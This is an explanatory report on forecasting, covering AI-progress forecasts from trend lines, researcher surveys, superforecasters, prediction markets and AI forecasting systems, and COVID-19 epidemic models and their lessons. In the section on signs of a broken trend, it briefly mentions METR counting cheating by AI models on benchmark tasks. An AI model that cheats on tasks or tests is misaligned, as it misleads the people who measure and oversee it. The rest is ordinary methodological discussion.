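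Erdil gives examples of people who forecast badly by reasoning from AI's current abilities. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer could specify step by step. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could do that left out programming, mathematics and image generation. More recently, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks exposed to current language models (about 20%), the share of those worth automating (23%) and the cost saving on each (about 15%). Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a better version of today's language models, but expects AI to gain abilities it entirely lacks today.

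These examples count less against measured trends than against forecasts that hold the list of AI's abilities fixed. METR's trend line allows for growth and has been too slow more often than too fast. Erdil's alternative also has a weak empirical basis. Erdil takes the brain's computation as proof of what is sufficient, then assumes that the computation needed to discover an equally good algorithm is equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, between what researchers have already used and 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Erdil chose this equal spread for lack of evidence. It gives a chance of about 20% that researchers find such an algorithm by 2030, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. But Erdil is right that a coding trend does not show when AI will have research judgment, so anyone who uses the trend to forecast fully automated research has to add a separate assumption about how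 the two are connected.

### Signs of a broken trend

One disappointing model is weak evidence of a break in the trend. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. That is a difference of a factor of 2.4, about the same as the ratio of the upper error bound to the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. After two years the difference is a factor of six, which is much harder to explain as noise. Testing several models on the same tasks could reveal the change sooner, because their results share many of the same measurement errors.

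A convincing slowdown in time horizons would therefore appear in successive leading models from more than one company, at both 50% and 80% success, and on a task suite that still includes many tasks those models fail. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index should also slow from its recent 14 points a year at about the same time. If horizons flattened while the index kept rising, a saturated suite or a change in how METR counts cheating would be a more likely cause than a real slowdown. The same standards apply to an acceleration, which forecasting models of automated research predict. Claude Fable 5.2's jump on the index is a single result, and it will mark a new trend only if later models also stay above the old trend line.

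The trend line could also stay straight but stop being useful as a forecast. The clearest sign would be a year or more in which benchmark time horizons kept doubling every four months while companies' records of real work showed much slower growth. A forecaster can prepare for both kinds of failure by writing down in advance the fitting period, the success rate and the result that would count as a break. Otherwise, the forecaster can always choose a new starting year and fit another straight line.

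## Expert surveys, skilled forecasters and prediction markets

Human forecasters can use anything they know, whereas a trend line is based only on past data and a mechanistic model only on the causes built into it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) gives the example of a company forecasting the price of a building. A statistical model fitted to the prices of similar properties has no variable for a news report that the foundations next door are shifting, but anyone who reads the report can guess which way the price will go. People forecasting AI can likewise take into account a laboratory's announcement of a new training technique, or an election that changes who controls chip exports.

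Pooling makes judgment more accurate. If n people estimate the same date, each with a typical error of σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If each person's forecast is typically wrong by ten years and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of 100 forecasts is typically wrong by one year, because early and late forecasts partly cancel out. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel, so if the correlation is 0.5, the same average is typically wrong by seven years, and adding another thousand people hardly helps.

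### Tetlock's research on experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that this made him wonder what the word "expert" meant. Over about two decades he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 political and economic experts, and he published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. On average the experts did little better than chance and no better than well-informed people from other specialties. They did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas beat those who explained everything with one big theory, and famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. Accuracy fell towards chance for events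 about five years away.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions, most of which were settled within a year. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate 2% superforecasters. They kept their lead in later years, so their accuracy was not just luck. They tended to start from how often similar events had happened, and to revise their forecasts often and in small steps. In randomised experiments, brief training in probability and working in teams each improved accuracy.

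The tournament used a version of the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Surveys of AI researchers rely on knowledge of the subject, while tournaments rely on forecasting skill. Neither subject experts nor superforecasters are an obvious choice for forecasting AI. Alur and colleagues note that experts often forecast their own field badly, and that superforecasters' skill in one field does not necessarily carry over to another.

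### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led three surveys of AI researchers, using nearly the same questions each time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the other two, including the 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year.

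For each milestone, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the three points, then average the curves of all respondents. They publish the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

The survey asks about human-level AI in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is achieved when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

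| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in all three surveys it was more than 60 years later.

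Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and a job the respondent expected to be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Grace, Stewart and colleagues add in their 2024 preprint that some people may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

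A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their answers put it 17 years away. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so both count equally in the published date.

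Part of the 69-year gap may come from averaging the respondents' forecasts. Suppose 55% of respondents are sure that a milestone will arrive before 2040 and 45% are sure that it will arrive after 2100. The average curve reaches 50% before 2040. If a tenth of all respondents move to the later group, the curve reaches 50% only after 2100. Real opinions are less extreme, but when they are widely spread, a modest shift can move the 50% date by decades. The dates for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, were only ten years apart.

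Even so, people with settled beliefs about a date would not be so sensitive to wording. Most respondents probably work out an answer on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. A larger sample does not correct this, because it only shows more precisely how the average researcher responds to that wording. Other groups show the same effect. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey on human extinction, the median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when it asked for odds of one in some number.

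Changes in the answers to identically worded questions are more informative than the dates themselves. Both main dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and even the 34-year answer from 2023 was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The changes between 2016 and 2023 were less consistent. The date by which AI could do every task moved 14 years earlier, but the dates for automating surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers moved later.

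### LEAP and the Persuasion Tournament

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions roughly every month for three years. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Another 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Most questions are about quantities that will later be published, such as the share of US electricity that AI uses in 2030, so the institute can eventually score each participant. Panellists also explain their answers, which shows where they disagree and why.

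Some outcomes have no published measure. To ask how fast AI would progress by 2030, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what share of panellists would later choose each as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid one. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected its report after critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and that most would choose another, would also answer 23%.

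In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument brings experts and skilled forecasters closer to agreement. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. After months of this, the two groups' estimates of the main risks had hardly converged. This suggests that they disagreed about something deeper than facts one side had missed, such as how much weight to give a theoretical argument when there is no similar historical case.

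### Metaculus and prediction markets

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which scores people on accuracy when a question resolves. Its community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so it can respond to news within hours. Between 2023 and 2025, its median date for AGI moved from 2039 to 2031, according to Grace and colleagues.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 30% expects a 50% profit from buying, and such purchases push the price up. People who are willing to stake more money therefore have more influence on the price, which improves the forecast if they know more.

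Skilled forecasters and prediction markets both need exact rules for deciding what happened, and these rules can fail to match what people want to know. One Metaculus question about a weak form of AGI requires, among other things, that the system learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from the 1980s. An AI could transform office work without anyone testing it on that game. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) also complains that prediction platforms cover few questions and that people exploit the wording of the rules. Looser questions would let forecasters reinterpret their answers afterwards, so the better remedy is to ask several precise questions about the same development.

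### Objections to judgment, and replies

Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved AGI forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Defenders of judgment reply that people who do well on nearer questions deserve more trust, but results on those questions may not show which long-term views are right. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what comes after. Superforecasters also earned their reputation mainly on geopolitics, and they have underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts have, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

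The people who answer these surveys may not be representative. Only 21% of the researchers contacted for the 2016 survey took part, and those who think often about AGI may have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in the later surveys and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Who responds can still affect the results. In 2023, respondents who had done their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. In LEAP, by contrast, profession made little difference. Of 408 comparisons between professions, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. These checks cover only traits that the organisers recorded, which do not usually include interest in AGI.

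Forecasters also gain little from being right about distant events. Suppose the 20-cent contract settles in 20 years. The expected profit of 50% is then about 2% a year, and the trader may do better with a government bond, so the price can stay wrong. On a site like Metaculus, the score for a forecast about 2050 will come long after most people have stopped caring about it. The Persuasion Tournament dealt with this by rewarding participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. Such predictions can be scored quickly, and making them encourages people to take opposing views seriously, but the method also rewards guessing the consensus, which may be wrong.

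Herding is the hardest objection to answer, because correlated errors limit how much pooling forecasts can improve accuracy. Forecasters read the same blogs and look at the same charts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a round of LEAP that included a question on METR's time horizons, the measure on which the AI Futures Project built its model. Excluding the question about occupations, the judgment-based forecasts from 2021 to 2023 that Grace and colleagues list have medians between 2039 and 2060. The medians of the models they list range from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. The judgment-based forecasts may agree more closely because forecasters discounted absurd results, or because they had read one another's work.

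Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, markets and models all show it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because they share much of their information and some of their authors. Collecting forecasts before any discussion, as the Persuasion Tournament did, removes one source of herding. The lasting disagreement in that tournament also shows that forecasters don't always converge after talking to each other. But their forecasts could still all be wrong if they started with the same mistaken assumption.

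### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make this kind of forecast themselves. Alur and colleagues built one such system at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news separately, and each gives a probability. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among these estimates and runs more searches to resolve them. Finally, a statistical correction moves the answer away from 50%, because language models give probabilities that are too close to it.

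The Forecasting Research Institute compares such systems with people on ForecastBench. A program generates half of the test's questions from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to score better than the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction platforms.

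Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team and sells superforecasters' work, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working mostly alone, although teams do better. The institute acknowledges that extrapolating from the 2024 results becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Alur and colleagues have evidence that their own system does more than copy. On 1,610 questions from active markets, it did slightly worse than the market price, but combining the two beat the price alone, so the system must have added some information.

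The Metaculus tournaments avoid most of these problems. Their questions are new, the human professionals can discuss them with one another, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best AI systems scored against ten professionals:

| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
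| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about a quarter of a percent less. The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten, so pooling more forecasts did not make up for including weak ones.

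de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a reason for the improvement. In half an hour an AI can do research that would take a skilled person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, still thinks that AI has worse judgment than people, but now believes that people often use judgment as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do. If so, judgment matters less on questions with plenty of data than the example of the shifting foundations suggests. It should matter most where records are thin, and AGI is such a case.

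### Questions that remain untested

These contests mostly involve events a few weeks or months away. Decision-makers more often need to know what would happen if they acted. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still does not know whether a given policy would change that chance. METR (2025) tried a more useful format in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate if AI systems reached certain results on tests of research ability.

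AI systems may be worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that they did significantly worse when the institute tested this about a year earlier. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a new test.

Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. In Alexander's example, a forecaster may correctly predict that the economy will be weak if the Democrats win. But they might win because the economy was already weak, in which case their victory would not be the cause. Real elections happen only once, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Whether skill in the game carries over to real policy is another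 open question.

Forecasts over decades are harder still to check. No language model has existed long enough to have a track record on them, and testing today's models on old questions is unreliable because they may have learned the answers in training. The Forecasting Research Institute has nevertheless started using AI for such forecasts. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a group of AI models that estimate catastrophic risks every week, including how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The weekly estimates can show how the models react to news, but good scores on ForecastBench are weak evidence that their probabilities of catastrophe are right.

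## Mechanistic and statistical models of epidemics

During the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters used mechanistic models, fitted curves and human judgment to predict the same death counts, and within weeks they could check which predictions had been right. Governments also acted on forecasts, and their actions changed the number of deaths.

### The SIR model and the bell curve

The basic mechanistic model of an epidemic is about a century old. It divides a population into people who are susceptible to the disease, people who are infected, and people who have recovered or died, which gives it the name SIR. Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe it with three equations, in which s, i and r are the fractions of the population in each group:

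ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the fraction of infected people who recover or die each day, so a γ of 0.1 means infections last ten days on average. Their ratio, β ÷ γ, is the *reproduction number* R₀, the number of people each early case infects. Infections peak when the susceptible fraction has fallen to 1 ÷ R₀, because each case then infects only one other person. Many models, known as SEIR models, add an "exposed" group (the E) of people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on.

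At the start of an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − γ. Forecasters can therefore estimate β − γ from early case counts, but not the ratio β/γ, which determines the peak. If β is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, infections initially grow by about 10% a day and peak with 15% of the population infected at once. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.2, they initially grow at the same rate but peak at 6%.

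Curve-fitting does not use these groups and rates. A common choice is a bell curve, which rises and falls symmetrically and is defined by its height, width and peak date. Suppose a city of one million people counts 100 infected residents, then 200, 400 and 800 over the next three weeks. One modeller uses the SIR model with β at 0.2 and γ at 0.1. Another takes the peak date, week 8, from a city that locked down early, and fits the height and width of a bell curve to the counts.

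| Week | People infected | SIR model | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | 200 | 201 | 211 |
| 2 | 400 | 405 | 422 |
| 3 | 800 | 815 | 758 |
| Peak | not yet known | 153,000 in week 13 | 2,900 in week 8 |

Both models match the four counts to within 6%, less than the usual error in case reporting, but the peaks they predict differ more than fiftyfold. The counts are not enough to tell which model is right, because that depends on what residents do next. If residents soon cut their contacts by more than half, β falls below γ, infections start to decline at once, and the SIR projection is far too high. If they change nothing, the bell curve is far too low.

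### Imperial College and the IHME in 2020

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by Neil Ferguson, published projections of the Covid-19 epidemic in Britain and the United States. Their mechanistic model, which they first built in 2005 to plan for pandemic influenza, simulates individual people. It assigns them to households, schools and workplaces, and the virus spreads between those who meet. The team based the properties of the disease on data from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began.

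*COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, an opinion article, recounts the team's main estimates that without measures to suppress the virus, 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The measures would have to be in force for more than two thirds of the next two years. To bring the reproduction number down to about 1, a country would need to isolate cases, have everyone keep their distance, and either quarantine households or close schools and universities. Adiga and colleagues write that after this report the British and US governments began to consider full lockdowns, which had been practically impossible even to discuss in Western countries.

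Ten days later the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, released a curve-fitted forecast. Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, explain its reasoning. Mechanistic models implied that nearly everyone would catch the virus, but in Wuhan deaths had peaked long before that, after people began keeping their distance. Mechanistic models also relied on assumptions taken from other viruses, which might not hold for this one. The IHME therefore fitted a curve to cumulative deaths:

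D(t) = (p ÷ 2) × (1 + erf(a × (t − b)))

Here p is the final number of deaths, b is the date of the peak, a determines how steeply deaths rise, and erf is the Gaussian error function, an S-shaped curve. Daily deaths then follow a bell curve, so the IHME was assuming that they would fall as fast as they had risen. Wuhan was the only place that had been through a whole wave, so the IHME used it to estimate how social distancing affects the date of the peak. It therefore also assumed that distancing would work in America as it had in Wuhan.

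Deaths fell much more slowly than that. For New York, the IHME's forecast of 27 March had a median of 10,243 deaths and an upper limit of 26,444, but 31,125 people had died by 22 June. In April the IHME forecast about 60,000 deaths in the first American wave. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* (James, Salomon and colleagues, 2021) reports that the country passed that number before the end of the month and had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July. The IHME's intervals were also much too narrow. Findl and Suárez cite an early evaluation in which the next day's deaths fell outside the 95% interval 70% of the time.

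On 17 April the IHME replaced its single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 bell curves whose peaks were two days apart, so that predicted deaths could fall more slowly than they had risen. From the end of April, as *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes, it combined its estimates of death rates with an SEIR model, the kind of model it had rejected a month earlier.

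By then, officials had used the first version. It reportedly influenced White House discussions of strategy, even as epidemiologists criticised it as too optimistic. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* reports that policymakers in Hawaii used the IHME website because they had no other guidance on whether to convert hotel rooms or a convention centre into hospital wards. Fewer than five people had died of COVID-19 in Hawaii, so the IHME estimated the state's need for beds from the ratio of hospital patients to deaths in the seven American locations with the most cases.

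The Imperial team's largest numbers are harder to judge, because neither country let the virus spread unchecked. Sweden, which did not lock down, offers a closer test. Researchers there adapted the Imperial model to forecast the effects of the Swedish policy of the time. They forecast a median of 96,000 deaths, with a 95% interval from 52,000 to 183,000, and expected demand for intensive care to exceed normal capacity 40-fold in May. By 18 June fewer than 5,000 people had died, and at least a fifth of intensive-care capacity was free at the peak. Another Swedish group's SEIR model fitted reported deaths well up to 20 April, but its totals were also far too high.

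Adiga and colleagues think long-term forecasts went wrong mainly because people adapted their behaviour and modellers had little data on how they did so. Christopher Murray, the IHME's director, had similarly complained that the Imperial model assumed people would "live their lives and not change anything". Imperial's projection without interventions did leave out voluntary caution, but the complaint was unfair because the team had also simulated five kinds of intervention. The IHME's model allowed for a response, but copied it from one Chinese city. Neither group had a way to work out how Americans or Europeans would react as deaths rose and fell.

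### How accuracy changes with lead time

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, mostly on deaths one to four weeks ahead. It used the *weighted interval score*, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them, so lower scores are better. The baseline forecast was that deaths would stay at the latest week's level.

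Eighteen of the 27 models beat this baseline, and the best single model had 37% less error. The leading group included both mechanistic and mostly statistical models, and using extra data, such as how much people were moving around, did not guarantee a good score. So this comparison gives no general reason to prefer either type at lead times of up to a month.

Errors grew with lead time. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error at 20 weeks was three to four times the error at one week. But the baseline's error grew faster than that of the better models, so 19 models beat it at four weeks and only 11 at one week. The models were least reliable at turning points, when hospitals most needed a warning, and they tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they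 were falling.

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, examined which kinds of model forecast best at longer horizons. They classified 61 models from the Hub by design and compared the errors in their 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths, made up to 20 weeks in advance. Non-mechanistic models had smaller errors than ordinary compartmental models (the SIR family) for the first few weeks, but larger errors beyond four or five weeks.

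Compartmental models did best at every lead time if the modeller also used *state resetting*, which means adjusting the model's current numbers of susceptible and infected people to fit the latest data before projecting. Without this step, the projection starts from numbers that contain the model's accumulated errors. Rahmandad and colleagues warn that these are correlations, and that teams that reset their models may simply have been more skilled.

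They therefore built a very simple model of their own to test the idea. It has the four SEIR groups, state resetting, an effect of the weather and a transmission rate that depends on recent deaths:

β = β₀ × w ÷ (1 + αf)^k

In this formula, β₀ is the transmission rate when nobody is worried, w is the effect of the weather, f is the perceived risk of death, and α and k determine how strongly people respond. If αf and k are both 1, caution halves transmission. When deaths rise, people become careful and transmission falls. Deaths then fall, people relax, and another wave begins.

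Rahmandad and colleagues' model ranked second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead, although it left out vaccines, age and hospitals. Without the behavioural response to deaths, it did worse than most of the Hub's models. State resetting improved forecasts up to about eight weeks ahead, but the behavioural response helped much more. Another of the leading long-range models was the IHME's, which had become mechanistic and assumed that governments would impose restrictions once daily deaths passed eight per million people. Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the events, so they may have benefited from hindsight, and their data end in March 2021, before mass vaccination and the Delta variant.

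The same feedback explains why repeating the latest death count was so hard to beat as a forecast. If each case infects more than one other person, deaths rise until people become careful, and if each infects fewer than one, deaths fall and people relax. The reproduction number therefore keeps returning to about 1, at which deaths stay constant. The naive forecast happens to match this effect, which many elaborate models left out.

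*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) compared 14 models' forecasts of the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days ahead. It used 324 simulated outbreaks that varied in the severity of the disease, how long its stages lasted and how people's movements changed. Every mechanistic model ranked higher at 14 days than at 7, while every autoregressive model, which predicts each day from the days before it, ranked lower. The average percentage error of the best-ranked autoregressive model rose from 31% to 110%, while that of an SEIR model using data on people's movements rose from 21% to 41%.

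This only moderately supports the reversal that Rahmandad and colleagues found. The outbreaks came from a mechanistic simulator, which may have favoured mechanistic models. A plain exponential curve had the lowest average percentage error at both lead times. Giving one of the SIR-type models the simulator's true recovery rates hardly helped it. When Béchade and colleagues tested the models on real hospital data from five countries in 2020, the ranks of the mechanistic models barely changed between lead times of 7 and 14 days.

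### Human forecasters in Germany and Poland

Most of the Hub's models involved human judgment, since researchers chose the assumptions and often adjusted the results. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) tested judgment on its own. For 21 weeks from October 2020, the team collected forecasts from researchers and volunteers through a web application and averaged them. They compared this crowd forecast with two of their own partly mechanistic models and with an ensemble of other teams' models. Their renewal model extended the latest rate of spread, and their convolution model estimated deaths from earlier cases.

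| Forecast two weeks ahead | Error for cases | Error for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1 | 1 |
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

The crowd of human forecasters did better than the model ensemble on cases and worse on deaths. Cases depend on policy and behaviour, which forecasters could follow in the news. When Germany announced a partial lockdown on 2 November, the crowd adjusted to the new trend faster than any of the models. Deaths follow cases after a measurable delay, which a computer can apply more consistently than a person can. The crowd was also badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals for cases contained the true number 55% of the time at two weeks and 38% at four.

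The experiment was small, with only 32 participants and typically about six for each forecast. The only two people who submitted forecasts every week were among the study's authors. Still, the result makes sense, because judgment helped most when important information was in the news but not yet in the data, while the models helped most when the delay between two measured quantities was known.

### What ensembles add

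In the American comparison, the Hub's ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, slightly better than the best single model. It was also more consistent. It ranked first less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Officials must choose a model without knowing which will do best next month, so this consistency is a bigger advantage than the slightly lower average error.

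The method of combining forecasts also matters. On the real hospital data, Béchade and colleagues found that the median of the 14 models had an average error of 27% at 14 days, compared with 145% for the mean, because a few absurd forecasts can distort a mean. One of the 14 models repeated the past week's average. Its error was 38%, and only one other model did better. An ensemble that changed its models' weights with the speed of transmission did best on simulated outbreaks, but the plain median did better on most measures on the real data. In the simulations, the ensemble's errors also tended to be larger when its component models disagreed more.

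Ensembles do not always beat the best single model, and they cannot remove an error that all their component forecasts share. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) fixed their evaluation rules before collecting ten weeks of forecasts from 13 teams. Their ensembles did well but did not clearly beat the best single models. After British case numbers peaked in July 2021, every method in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, including the crowd and the ensemble, predicted a fall in deaths that did not occur. James and colleagues describe a similar failure among ten models of HIV in South Africa. A later national survey showed that most or all of the models had erred in the same direction on some outcomes.

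### Forecasts that change behaviour

A model's accuracy score does not show whether the model can guide policy. If a model projects 10,000 deaths, a government responds with a lockdown and 1,000 people die, the projection looks ten times too high even if it correctly described what would have happened without the lockdown. Adiga and colleagues ask whether such a forecast was wrong or helped to prevent the worst case. We cannot tell from accuracy alone, because nobody observes the outcome without the lockdown.

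An accurate forecast can also mislead. Bosse and colleagues point out that forecasters may already have allowed for a future intervention. If they predict few deaths because they expect a lockdown, an official who takes the low number as a reason not to lock down would remove the condition the forecast depended on. The Hub asked teams to account for every possible change in policy and behaviour, so its forecasts could mislead anyone who used them to choose a policy in this way.

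In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized economists' use of relationships fitted to past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, to predict the effects of new policies. He argued that these relationships depend partly on how people respond to the policy in force, so a new policy can change them. This argument is now known as the *Lucas critique*. If a government accepts higher inflation to reduce unemployment, for example, workers come to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages, and the old relationship no longer holds.

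A death curve fitted during a lockdown may predict next week's deaths very well while the lockdown lasts, but it cannot show the effect of reopening schools. In an SIR model, a researcher can represent reopening by changing only the transmission rate, since the policy does not affect the recovery rate. This is the best reason to use a mechanistic model for policy even when a fitted curve has a better forecasting record.

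The mechanistic model still needs an estimate of how much the policy will change transmission, and past data may be of little help in making one. James and colleagues describe four malaria models, fitted to the same setting, that researchers used to compare 16 ways of giving preventive drugs to whole populations. The models largely agreed on which options were better but produced very different estimates of how much each would achieve. Even the behavioural formula of Rahmandad and colleagues is open to Lucas's objection, because they estimated people's response to the risk of death using data from before most people could be vaccinated, and a vaccinated population might respond differently.

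### Scoring scenario projections

The Imperial team projected 2.2 million American deaths in a scenario where the country did nothing to suppress the virus. Bracher and colleagues explain that researchers cannot score most such projections directly, because the scenarios usually never happen and there is no outcome to compare the projections with. Researchers can instead score the projection for the scenario that came closest to real events, but some of that scenario's assumptions will still have been wrong, so a large error might come from those assumptions or from the model.

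Fitting ordinary data is weak evidence that a model will predict the effects of a new policy. Eight tuberculosis models fitted to South Africa's infection rate for 2012 gave very different trends up to 2025, some rising steeply and others falling. Agreement with the 2012 figure was therefore little help in deciding which model to trust on a new policy. James and colleagues suggest also testing the steps inside a mechanistic model, which a pure curve fit doesn't have. For instance, researchers can compare the modelled risk that a hidden tuberculosis infection becomes active with medical studies of that risk. Such tests can expose a bad model before anyone tries the policy, but a model that passes can still be wrong about how people will respond.

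### From epidemics to AI

The results on ensembles and feedback are the easiest to apply to AI. A median of several AI forecasts should be safer than a single model chosen in advance. Modellers should also restart their models from the latest measurements, as the best epidemic modellers did. The trend in AI time horizons is open to the Lucas critique because it comes from years without a strict limit on AI development. It may predict next year's models well if there is still no such limit, but it cannot show what a pause or a tight limit on chips would do. A widely believed AI forecast could also change the outcome it predicts by attracting investment or prompting regulation.

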